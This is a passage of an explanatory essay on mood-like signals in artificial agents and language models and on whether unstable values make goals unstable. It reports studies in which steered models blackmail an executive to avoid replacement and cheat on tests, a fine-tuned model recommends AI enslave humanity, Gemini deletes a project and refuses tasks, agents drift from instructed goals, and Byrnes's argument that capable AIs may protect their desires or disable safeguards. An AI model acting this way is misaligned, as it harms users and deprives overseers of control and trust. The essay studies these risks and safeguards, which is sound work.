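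*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that more intense emotional wording produced only modest further changes, whether people or language models had written it. The way a choice is presented may be a more serious weakness. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that default options, recommendations and highlighting affected AI agents differently from people, and that examples of more human-like behaviour did little to reduce the effect. These methods can steer an agent without involving a running summary of surprises.

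An outsider usually controls only the text an agent reads. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes emotional prompts from emotion steering, which changes a model's internal representations directly. Steering requires access to the model itself, so mainly developers and people running models with public weights can do it.

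## Mood-like signals in artificial agents and language models

An outsider can exploit an agent's mood only if the agent has one, and few artificial systems do. A mood in this sense is a shared, slow-moving summary of surprises that also changes how the agent values what happens next. Most systems that have one are small simulations deliberately designed that way.

### Agents with built-in emotions

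Engineers have built models of emotion into learning agents since the late 1990s. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on the subject. Some of this work is meant to speed up learning, and some is meant to let robots show people their internal state.

Many of these emotions are not moods. One source of emotion in the survey is homeostasis, in which an agent tries to keep an internal quantity, such as its sugar level, within limits. A low sugar level makes food more rewarding. Like a mood, this quantity is global, changes fairly slowly and affects valuation, but it depends on what the agent needs, regardless of what the agent expected. Moerland and colleagues also point out that emotions in these agents may well persist after learning has finished, whereas a mood made of prediction errors fades.

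The simulated society in *Analyzing the effects of memory biases and mood disorders on social performance* comes closer. Its agents meet in pairs and choose how much to cooperate, from 0 to 1. Each agent uses the past meetings it recalls to predict how much its partner will cooperate, then cooperates that much itself. Its mood shifts when a partner cooperates more or less than expected, and it is more likely to recall meetings that produced an emotion similar to its current mood.

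This signal counts as a mood, but it changes the agent's expectations instead of the reward, which reverses its effect on the next surprise. Suppose a partner cooperated at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in the past. An agent that recalls all three meetings expects 0.57, so cooperation of 0.6 is slightly better than expected. An agent in a good mood that recalls only the two best meetings expects 0.7, so 0.6 is worse than expected. A good mood therefore tends to correct itself. It might still escalate between two agents, since an agent that expects more also cooperates more, which improves its partner's mood.

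Manic agents earned about 70% more than rational ones, bipolar agents about 10% more, and depressed agents about 60% less. These differences can't be attributed to mood alone, because the designers also gave manic agents a stronger drive to interact and depressed agents a weaker one, and set the size of each agent's social network by its type. Among rational agents, changing how strongly mood affected recall made no significant difference to earnings.

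Deep-learning agents can have something similar to optimism. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots that keep more than one estimate of each action's value. In its optimistic setting, the agent uses the average of the estimates. In its pessimistic setting, it subtracts an amount that grows with their disagreement. After each episode, the program compares the total reward with that of the previous episode and credits or blames the setting the agent used for the change.

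One setting, chosen according to recent improvement in rewards, affects the value of every action. However, success doesn't make this agent more optimistic in general. If rewards rise during a pessimistic episode, the agent becomes more likely to choose pessimism again. It is searching for the more useful bias, and it lacks the feedback loop through which a good mood reinforces itself.

### Why standard training damps the loop

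Ordinary training programs keep many running averages, but they usually subtract them, as in reward centring, so the effect is the opposite of a mood's.

Advantage normalisation, a common step in training language models by reinforcement learning, is even closer to a mood in reverse. The model writes a batch of answers, a grader scores them, and the program calculates each answer's advantage. Before updating the model, the program often subtracts the batch's average advantage from each answer's advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. That average summarises how well the model has just done across unrelated tasks, so it is almost the mood that Bennett and colleagues defined, except that it covers only one batch.

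Suppose three answers have advantages of 3, 2 and 1. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the resulting good mood would strengthen the updates. Subtracting the average advantage instead leaves 1, 0 and −1, so training discourages the third answer even though it was better than expected.

A popular variant, group relative policy optimisation, compares several answers to the same question. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a group of eight produces these training signals:

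| Correct answers | Signal for a correct answer | Signal for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

Each success counts for less as success becomes more common. The calculation also cancels any mood bias that affects the whole group equally. If a good mood added 0.5 to all eight scores, the average would also rise by 0.5 and the signals would stay the same. If the mood multiplied the scores by 1.2, dividing by the standard deviation would remove that factor. Only a bias that changed while the grader was scoring the group could affect the signals.

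Programs subtract these averages because a policy update depends on which action was better, and a reward that every action shares adds noise without helping to compare them. In the fruit-tree example, the shared part was useful because the animal wanted to forecast how much fruit the next tree would bear. An agent can thus benefit from amplifying the shared part when it forecasts rewards and removing it when it compares actions.

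Reversing the sign puts f below 1, which makes ln f negative, so T in the drift equations can't become positive. With a reward of 10, both step sizes at 0.1 and f = 0.8, T is about −0.42, versus −0.2 for an agent without a mood bias. The swings disappear, but the agent settles more slowly. A small error in its estimate eventually takes about 27 updates to halve, compared with 7 without the bias. Subtraction isn't a complete safeguard either, since the shared average in Rojas and Lee's Breakout agents sometimes diverged.

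### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has built in. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made bad financial decisions. Sutskever saw no good equivalent in machine learning, partly because value functions play only a small part in training current models.

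The argument has a long history in research on artificial agents. Moerland and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's studies of similar patients in the 1990s helped start the field they survey. But the example supports a role for emotions in general better than a role for mood. To choose between two pairs of socks, a person has to value one above the other, and a signal that affects both equally doesn't help. Someone without moods might be slow to notice that life has improved, but they wouldn't obviously have trouble choosing socks.

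Language models may also have more of a value function than one would expect from their training methods. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be correct. The predictions stayed about as accurate when the network used fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Switching off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Switching off a random 1% had almost no effect, and neither did switching off the value neurons when the task was to recall facts.

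Xu and colleagues also found neurons whose activity tracks surprise. To measure surprise, they had the model finish each partial solution many times and compared its success rate before and after every paragraph. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found the key step, and in another it dropped where the reasoning went wrong.

A model with these neurons has the components of a mood, but nobody has shown that it adds up the surprises. One could test this by giving it two unrelated problems in a row and checking whether good or bad luck on the first changes its predicted chance of solving the second. The problems' difficulty would also have to be unrelated, because otherwise a model that has just failed at a hard problem may have good reason to expect another hard one. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and say that the neurons they switched off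 may partly overlap with ones that simply have large activations.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) describes a stronger candidate for a mood-like signal, from work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov. They compared a model's activations when it was rewarded and when it was punished in an emotionally neutral task. The difference lined up with positive and negative emotion concepts, tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and affected behaviour such as backtracking. This is evidence of a signal about success that influences action, but to be a mood, it would also have to accumulate over several outcomes and carry over to other tasks.

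### Emotion representations in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed study of emotion inside a language model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that represents an emotion such as "desperate" or "calm". Steering means adding the vector to the model's activations while it runs, which strengthens the pattern, or subtracting it, which weakens the pattern.

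The vectors directly affect what the model prefers, so an emotion-like state can change how it values activities. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. An activity that scores 200 points higher than another should be chosen over it about three quarters of the time. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

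Two further experiments tested whether the model would misbehave. In one, the model acts as a company's email assistant, learns that it will be replaced, and discovers that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. This experiment used an earlier version of the model because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test. In the other, the model must write a function that adds up a list of numbers impossibly fast, and can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the tests.

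| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

When Sofroniew and colleagues made the model more desperate, its reasoning in the cheating task showed no clear sign of emotion, so someone reading the transcript would not have noticed the cause.

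A single running measure of good and bad feeling could not produce these effects. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering towards anger increased it up to a point, beyond which the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead. The main dimension of variation across the emotion vectors runs from negative to positive, but it accounts for only 26% of the total.

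In one transcript, the "desperate" vector behaved rather like a tally of setbacks. Its activity rose as the model repeatedly failed the tests and fell once a dishonest solution had passed. But a model that simply recognised a worsening situation would show the same pattern. The vector also became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and needed to be efficient, although the model may not have expected to use fewer.

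The comparison with mood is weakest on persistence, because the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story. To look for a signal that reflects a speaker's emotion at all times, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary text it responded weakly, mostly to passages with little emotional content, so they didn't accept it as evidence of a lasting state.

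A language model may not need a mood-like signal, because it can use any earlier part of the conversation to recompute the appropriate emotion each time it writes a word. In two versions of a message, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the same anniversary party. The difference persisted in the model's processing through the identical text and as it prepared its reply. The effect outlasted its cause, which is one mark of a mood, but it came from the user's account of their marriage rather than from the model's own results.

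Post-training also had a lasting effect on these emotions. Claude became more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "exuberant", by similar amounts on neutral and upsetting prompts (correlation 0.90). This resembles the shifted scale in Byrnes's account of depression more than a mood that follows recent events.

### An induced state that colours a place

If language models have a mood bias, things they encounter in a good state should seem better afterwards. Berg and Kaiser in effect tested this on seven models with public weights. Each model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. During visits to one zone, the researchers added a vector for positive or negative feeling. They then switched it off and asked the model to choose where to continue.

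The models tended to choose the zone they had visited in the better state. This result alone is weak evidence, because a steered model also writes more cheerful descriptions and can read them when it chooses. In a second version, the model therefore wrote all the descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only while the model reread the passages about one zone, so the words were identical in every condition and only the model's stored intermediate results differed. Five of the seven models still showed a clear preference, which grew with steering strength. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had smaller effects.

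This resembles Eldar and Niv's slot-machine experiment, where some people preferred machines they had played after winning a prize draw. In the language model, a temporary state changed the value of whatever the model encountered at the time, and the change outlasted the state. This is the best evidence so far that something like a mood bias can operate in a language model. But the researchers created the state themselves, so the language-model experiment doesn't show that successes and failures would produce it.

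The value also seems to belong to the zone. Steering passages about visits by a woman called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. The model also predicted that Sam, who had never seen either zone, would share the preference. There could be a lingering general mood as well, but this test would not detect it if it raised the value of both zones equally.

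In a separate experiment, one of the models could use a tool to remove the steering, but did not know what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under steering in random directions and 4–5% under positive steering. It rarely gave itself positive steering when it could. An agent that removes bad states and ignores good ones would be easier to influence with unpleasant experiences than with pleasant ones, although a single model is weak evidence for that.

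### Distress spirals in Gemma and Gemini

Repeated failure produces something that looks like a worsening mood in some models. Users of Google's Gemini reported in 2025 that it sometimes expressed self-loathing, and in one case deleted a project. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) reproduced the behaviour by rejecting models' answers several times in a row. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, over 4,000 replies per model.

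The average negative-emotion score of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or more, which means strong negative emotion. Gemini models also expressed distress, though they stayed coherent. For the other models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo, less than 1% of conversations reached a score of 5 or more.

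Post-training, the training that follows the initial stage, seems to cause the difference. Soligo and colleagues gave models the opening of a reply, cut off before any emotion appeared, and let them continue it. The post-trained version of Gemma expressed strong distress in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the version without post-training. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

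It is unclear whether Gemma's distress reflects accumulated prediction errors. If a model expected to succeed but kept failing, its mood would worsen at first, then lift as it came to expect rejection. If the step sizes for updating its expectations and mood were both 0.3, its mood would be worst after the third rejection and less than half as bad after the eighth. If both were 0.1, its mood would still be worsening at the eighth. The steady rise in distress over eight turns therefore fits a slow mood, but it also fits a model that never adjusts its expectations. A conversation of 30 or 40 rejections would distinguish the two.

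Another result suggests that the text itself keeps the distress going. Soligo and colleagues took extremely distressed replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, reworded the rest and had models finish them. No model consistently recovered, although there were no new rejections. On this explanation, each despairing sentence makes another more likely, and the model needs no internal count of failures. To distinguish the two explanations, one could keep the rejections in the conversation but replace the model's earlier replies with calm ones.

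Gemma's distress spirals were easy to prevent. The researchers collected 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one distressed and one calm, and trained the model to prefer the calm one. The share of strongly distressed replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to other kinds of question, and scores on maths and reasoning tests did not drop. Training on the calm replies alone did not work.

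The fix apparently changed the model's internal state as well as its wording. Measurements in the middle layers showed less negative emotion, even when the retrained model read very frustrated text. The fix did not help much once a spiral had begun, since 38% of the retrained model's continuations of extremely distressed replies still scored 5 or more. The study measured tone and did not test whether a distressed model values outcomes differently, so the question of mood bias remains open. Gemini 2.5 Flash did sometimes refuse to continue a task, which is at least a change in behavior.

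### An external mood for a chatbot

A developer can also attach a mood to a language model from outside. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a small model a mood score that a separate program updated after every turn and wrote into the next prompt:

next change = inertia × last change + (1 − inertia) × (sentiment − score)

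new score = score + next change

The sentiment comes from a word list that rates the latest exchange as positive or negative. In a scripted 25-turn conversation, the user turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With an inertia of 0 or 0.8, the score became positive again at around turn 14 in all five runs, but with 0.95 it never did.

The formula explains why. If the sentiment stays fixed, the score swings around it with a period of

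2π / arccos(√inertia)

That is about 14 turns for an inertia of 0.8 and 28 turns for 0.95, which is longer than the whole conversation. So a mood with too much inertia can swing by itself, even if no learned value feeds back into it. With an inertia of 0, the score is the sentiment of the previous turn.

This signal is global, and at high inertia it is slow. It also forms a loop, because the score affects what the model writes, which in turn affects the score. But it summarizes the tone of a conversation rather than the agent's success, so a user who politely reported repeated failures could leave the agent in a good mood.

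### Broad change without a mood

Even a language model with a true mood could drift only in a limited way during a conversation, because its parameters normally stay fixed after training. Any distorted values would exist only in the conversation's text and the model's stored intermediate results, and would disappear with them. During training, the reward usually comes from an outside grader, so the model's own state can't inflate it. The risk would grow if a model graded its own work or kept notes between conversations.

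However, further training can lastingly change a model's behavior, even on subjects far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the original model gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity.

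The model seems to have picked up on the intention that the training examples implied and applied it to everything else. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the broad effect did not appear. The effect resembles overgeneralisation by mood, but the examples contained no rewards, so there were no reward prediction errors to add up. A running sum of such errors also could not switch on and off with a phrase in the request, as the misaligned answers did in another version, where the model learned to write flawed code only when that phrase appeared.

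## Whether unstable values mean unstable goals

The model that recommended enslaving humanity after being trained on insecure code behaved as if it had acquired a new aim. An agent that overrates one supplier for 33 choices may still have its original aim and be wrong only about how to achieve it. Unstable values therefore don't automatically imply unstable goals, and the inference is stronger for some kinds of agent than for others.

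### Four premises and four agents

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent acts on learned values.
2. Mood moves those values.
3. The movement changes the order of the agent's ends, and not only of its means.
4. The new order lasts long enough to matter.

An end is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and a means is something it pursues because of what it leads to. If all four premises hold, the agent's goals are unstable.

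| Agent | Acts on learned values? | Does mood move them? | Do ends change order? | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple value learner | Yes | Yes, if it has a mood bias | Unclear, as it has no separate ends | For part of each swing, sometimes longer |
| Planner with a fixed utility function | No | Mood can move only its beliefs | No | Does not arise |
| Planner with a learned value function | Yes | Yes, if it has a mood bias | Yes, if the bias is strong enough | Until new rewards correct it |
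| Language model with fixed weights | Partly | Only an imposed state has done so | Unknown | Until its context disappears |

A simple value learner keeps one number for each option, such as a slot machine. Above the stability threshold, those numbers keep swinging, so the machine the agent steers towards may change every few dozen updates. The program doesn't mark some numbers as ends and others as means, so the swings can be described in more than one way. It seems better to say that the agent's goal is always payouts and that it is repeatedly wrong about where to find them, rather than that its goal keeps changing, because real payouts keep pulling the numbers back.

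The argument fails for a planner with a fixed utility function, a formula that scores outcomes and that learning cannot alter. Suppose a delivery robot's formula counts parcels delivered on time, and the robot chooses the plan with the highest expected count. It has 10 parcels and can take a tunnel or a bridge. The tunnel reliably gets 7 of them there on time. The bridge gets all 10 there on time if it is clear and none if it isn't. The bridge is clear 60% of the time, so its expected count is 6 and the tunnel is better. If a good mood raises the robot's estimate of that chance to 80%, the robot calculates an expected count of 8 for the bridge and takes it. On average it delivers fewer parcels on time, but it still ranks outcomes by the number delivered on time.

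This protection is limited because many planners search only a few steps ahead and use a learned estimate for everything after that. With steady rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, a planner that looks ten steps ahead gets about 90% of a plan's value from the learned estimate. If mood biases that estimate, the formula stays fixed but has little influence on what the agent does.

### When a means overtakes an end

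The argument is strongest for a planner that evaluates its plans with a learned value function. Byrnes describes such an agent in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. One part of the agent generates plans, and another assigns each plan a value, roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. Changing the value of one concept therefore changes the values of many plans. In Byrnes's example, a person who suddenly comes to love the moon might collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose anyone who tried to blow the moon up.

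In such an agent, useful things acquire value of their own. If keeping a to-do list helps with something the agent values, the list gains some value too, so the agent doesn't have to work out each time why lists are useful. Byrnes points out that nothing in the code fundamentally separates means from ends, and accepts that the agent might eventually pursue the means at the expense of the end. The hope is that a means will always have less value than the end it serves.

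A mood bias could remove that margin. Suppose human flourishing is worth 10 to the agent, and money, which it values as a means, is worth 6. With f = 1.5, if the agent learns about money in the best possible mood and about flourishing in the worst, it will value money at 9 and flourishing at 6.7. The order can reverse whenever f² exceeds the ratio of the two values, so any f above about 1.29 is enough here. This is a worst case because it requires two extreme moods at the right times, but milder moods could still reverse the order of two ends that were nearly equal in value.

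The argument's first premise is unproven for a language model with fixed weights, because value functions play only a small part in how developers train these models. That may change. Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that value functions should make training more efficient and that developers will use them in future if they don't already. The second premise is also unproven, because Berg and Kaiser themselves imposed the states that changed their models' preferences.

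An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes agents that learn from the results of their tasks by rewriting the software and instructions they run on, while the underlying model's weights stay frozen. If such an agent wrote down a distorted judgement, it could read that judgement again long after the conversation ended.

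### Feelings as values

People have moods and act on learned values, so they are a natural test of whether moods can reorder final goals. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these situations for their own sake. On this view, people normally acquire values by turning means into final goals. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept.

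Sotala prefers this account to the economist's idea of a preference, which records what someone chooses but not why. A list of choices cannot properly describe a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it. It also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law used to give landowners control of everything above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. One has to know why people cared about owning the space above their land to see why that was reasonable.

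If affect stores values, it should vary with a person's or animal's state, and Sotala gives examples where it does. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but salt-deprived rats like it, and they want it even before they have tasted it in that state. A person walking alone at night may find a familiar route unpleasant. Affect also spreads from one situation to others that could lead to it. Someone who avoids the zoo because they fear snakes may become anxious about any situation where a friend might invite them there. A value learner similarly passes the value of one state back to the states that lead to it.

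If Sotala is right, a mood that affects a person's feelings also changes their values, including some of their ends. But the salt example shows that a value can change for a good reason. The rat needs salt, so wanting it more doesn't make the rat's goals unstable in any worrying sense. Mood, by contrast, responds to surprises about anything, so it could make salt more attractive even when the rat has had plenty.

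Sotala also describes the theory as tentative. People can want things without liking them, and Sotala concentrates on liking because it seems closer to what people care about. Byrnes's "valence" is closer to wanting. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of a cold person who is motivated to go upstairs for a sweater but doesn't enjoy the walk. The distinction matters for goal stability because a mood that affected only liking could make life less pleasant without changing a person's choices, at least until they learned from the duller experiences.

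### Byrnes on shaping desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new activity, enjoying it and wanting to do it again. Desires can also disappear this way, as when a depressed person stops enjoying something and then stops wanting it. If a mood-like signal biased rewards, it would interfere with the learning of desires but could leave the learning of facts intact.

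Byrnes's main worry about this process is that, with enough learning, an agent's desires may fit its reward too well, including the reward's mistakes. This problem is almost the opposite of drift. If the reward depends on people giving positive feedback, for instance, a powerful AI might kidnap their families to force them to give it. One remedy is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point. But the agent then keeps whatever desires it has, and these may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers used in training.

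In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a "value drift dilemma" over whether to lock in an agent's values. If developers don't lock in any of them, they can't reason about what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, the agent may cope badly with those changes, and it loses the chance of moral growth. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but leans towards leaving values open to change, partly because human societies already work that way. The agent could use foresight to preserve the values that matter most to it.

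A mood bias makes both continuing to learn and stopping worse. An agent that continues will learn from distorted rewards, while stopping may leave the distortion in place.

Some reactions can also resist correction while learning continues. Byrnes discusses a fear of spiders, in which the thought of a spider triggers a strong bodily reaction. The brain may then have no independent signal that the reaction to a garden spider is unwarranted, so the fear can survive thousands of harmless encounters. In the main model of mood, by contrast, the real reward always enters the calculation, so the estimates keep returning towards the true values. An artificial agent would lose that protection if its predictions partly generated its own rewards.

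### How a passing swing could become permanent

A temporary change in values can have permanent effects if the agent does something irreversible. The earlier agent with f = 1.5 ranks a reward of 10 below one of 9 for about two updates in every five. Suppose the better option is a supplier whose contract the agent can cancel but never renew. If the agent reviews the contract once, at a random time, it has about a 40% chance of cancelling. If it can cancel at any time, and does so as soon as the supplier looks worse than the alternative, it will almost certainly cancel within the first full swing, or about 70 updates. The average accuracy of its estimates then hardly matters, because it cancels the first time it misranks the supplier.

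Byrnes expects highly capable AIs to protect their desires by default, especially desires about the distant future. A person leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because taking it would defeat their present purpose. An AI could reason similarly and avoid experiences that might change it, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. It could also change its own learning rate, or build a successor by copying itself with different rules for updating desires.

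An agent judges a plan to change itself by the values it has at the time. In the example with money and flourishing, an agent at the wrong point in a swing would protect its attachment to money. By the same reasoning, an agent in a neutral mood that foresees a swing has a reason to protect its undistorted values before the swing begins, which can prevent damage. The outcome therefore depends largely on when the agent first becomes able to change itself and what mood it is in then. Byrnes does not call self-protection inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires and think of themselves as older and wiser.

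A temporary mood can also affect later models through training data. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices during a bad spell and picks the worse of two options 80 times. A new model trained to imitate these choices will also pick the worse option about 80% of the time, even if it has no mood. Training the new model on the actual rewards could correct the mistake, though it would have only 20 examples of the better option to learn from.

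An agent's notes can have a similar effect. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarising can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent does something the user didn't want. If each summary made the preference 10% stronger, ten summaries would make it about 2.6 times as strong. This can happen without a mood, but a mood could push the summaries in a consistent direction.

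*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) shows that agents which keep modifying themselves can suffer lasting side effects. They frequently lost old skills as they gained new ones, whether they changed their workflow, tools, memory or underlying model. Methods designed to preserve earlier skills reduced these losses substantially. The losses were in ability, so they are only indirect evidence about goals.

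### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured "goal drift" in language models, but they use the term for departures from a goal written in the model's instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fund in a simulated stock market. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then used news stories and emails to push it towards the other goal.

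The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced drift significantly in every case.

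In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. This is closer to a case where a means replaces the end it was meant to serve. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money in the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although after the longest phases it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong stocks it already held.

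Mood is a possible cause, because some of the news stories described the fund as struggling, and a run of bad news could lower mood. But two follow-up tests favour another explanation, which is that the models seem to have copied the pattern of their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, most models drifted much less, so length was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the amount of nonsense. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

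Newer models resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated market and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

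In some of these tests, models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they already held. That looks more like continuing past behaviour than a change in what the model values. A model could pick up a mood from a transcript of someone else's setbacks, but copying the earlier behaviour is a simpler explanation of the result.

Coding agents drift from some instructions more than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to prioritise one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. In all ten runs, GPT-5 mini had broken the efficiency rule by the ninth task, but it rarely broke the opposite rule, which was to prioritise security. A mood that raised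 or lowered every value together would not produce this difference.

Whether GPT-5 mini's goals were unstable is also debatable. Training had probably given it a strong preference for security, and the comments gave it reasons to act on that preference. Its learned values may have stayed the same while its obedience to the instructions weakened. Some of the drift was worrying, though, because similar comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule that protected users' privacy.

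None of the three studies was designed to detect a mood. To test for one, researchers could give models identical records of past actions and vary only whether an unrelated task had gone better or worse than expected. If that outcome changed how well the models kept to their goal, mood would be a more plausible cause. For now, copying and persuasion account for most of what researchers have measured.

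### Safeguards and their costs

A designer who wants the benefits of a mood can limit its risks, usually at the price of slower adaptation. The fruit tree whose yield rises by 1 between visits gives a way to compare costs. With both step sizes at 0.2, these are the gaps between the yield and the animal's estimate:

| Design | Gap |
|---|---|
| No mood | 5 |
| Mood with a weight of 1 | 2.5 |
| Mood with a weight of 0.5 | 3.3 |
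| Mood that fades twice as fast | 3.3 |
| Mood that can add at most 1 to a reward | 4 |

Bounding the mood bias is the simplest safeguard. Halving its weight loses a third of the benefit in this example. A low f also limits the damage. Once an agent with f = 1.1 has learned two steady rewards, it will never prefer the smaller one if the larger is more than 21% greater. A designer could choose f based on which differences matter most.

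The design is also more stable if mood averages the errors in the actual rewards instead of the perceived ones, but it can then leave a larger gap. In the example of the rising yield, a mood with a weight of 1 closes the gap entirely if it averages perceived errors, but leaves a gap of 2.5 if it averages actual errors.

Scaling each surprise by the size of the usual reward keeps a change of units from making the agent unstable, but it slows adaptation. Suppose a reward rises from 100 to 110, with f = 1.2 and a mood step size of 0.1. Without scaling, the first surprise makes the next reward look about 16 larger than it is, which is more than the actual rise of 10. With scaling, the same surprise adds only 0.2. This makes the agent much safer, but it adapts hardly any faster than one without a mood.

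A mood that fades faster has less time to distort what the agent learns, but the designer has to speed up the fading without making mood more sensitive to surprises. Chang and Chou's model allows this, unlike Eldar and Niv's. If all the rates start at 0.1, doubling the rate of fading raises the threshold for the bias from 2 to 3. Faster fading also shortens the mood's memory, which makes it less useful for following long trends.

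The agent could also keep two sets of values. Mood would influence the set it uses for everyday choices. The agent would update the second set only with actual rewards and use it for major choices. If it learned about a good option in a bad mood, it would then still have an accurate estimate of that option for major choices. But the second set adapts at the ordinary speed, which in the fruit-tree example meant eleven rounds instead of four. And because the agent's everyday choices still depend on mood, the second set gets little new information about options the agent has stopped trying.

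A delay before irreversible acts gives a swing time to pass. For the agent with f = 1.5, the delay should last at least a full swing of about 70 updates, and the agent should act only if it rates the act as the best option throughout. Checking only at the start and end could catch the agent in the same mood both times. If the act would bring an extra 1 per update, waiting 70 updates loses 70, and some opportunities will expire. Far-sighted agents would need a longer delay, since their swings can take about 630 updates. The delay should also be outside the agent's control, because an agent in the middle of a swing might decide to remove it.

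The last safeguard is to monitor what the agent values as well as what it believes, since Eldar and Niv found biased preferences alongside unbiased beliefs. Watching behaviour isn't enough, because a desire that might affect future actions may not have affected past ones. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to visit Paris without ever having gone. A developer can read the numbers in a simple value function directly, but might have to offer a language model the same choices periodically and look for changes.

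Asking a model about its goals may help detect drift. In Arike and colleagues' hardest test, models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. But in Menon and colleagues' tests, models sometimes identified the right goal and still failed to act on it, so a developer would need to compare a model's statements with its choices.

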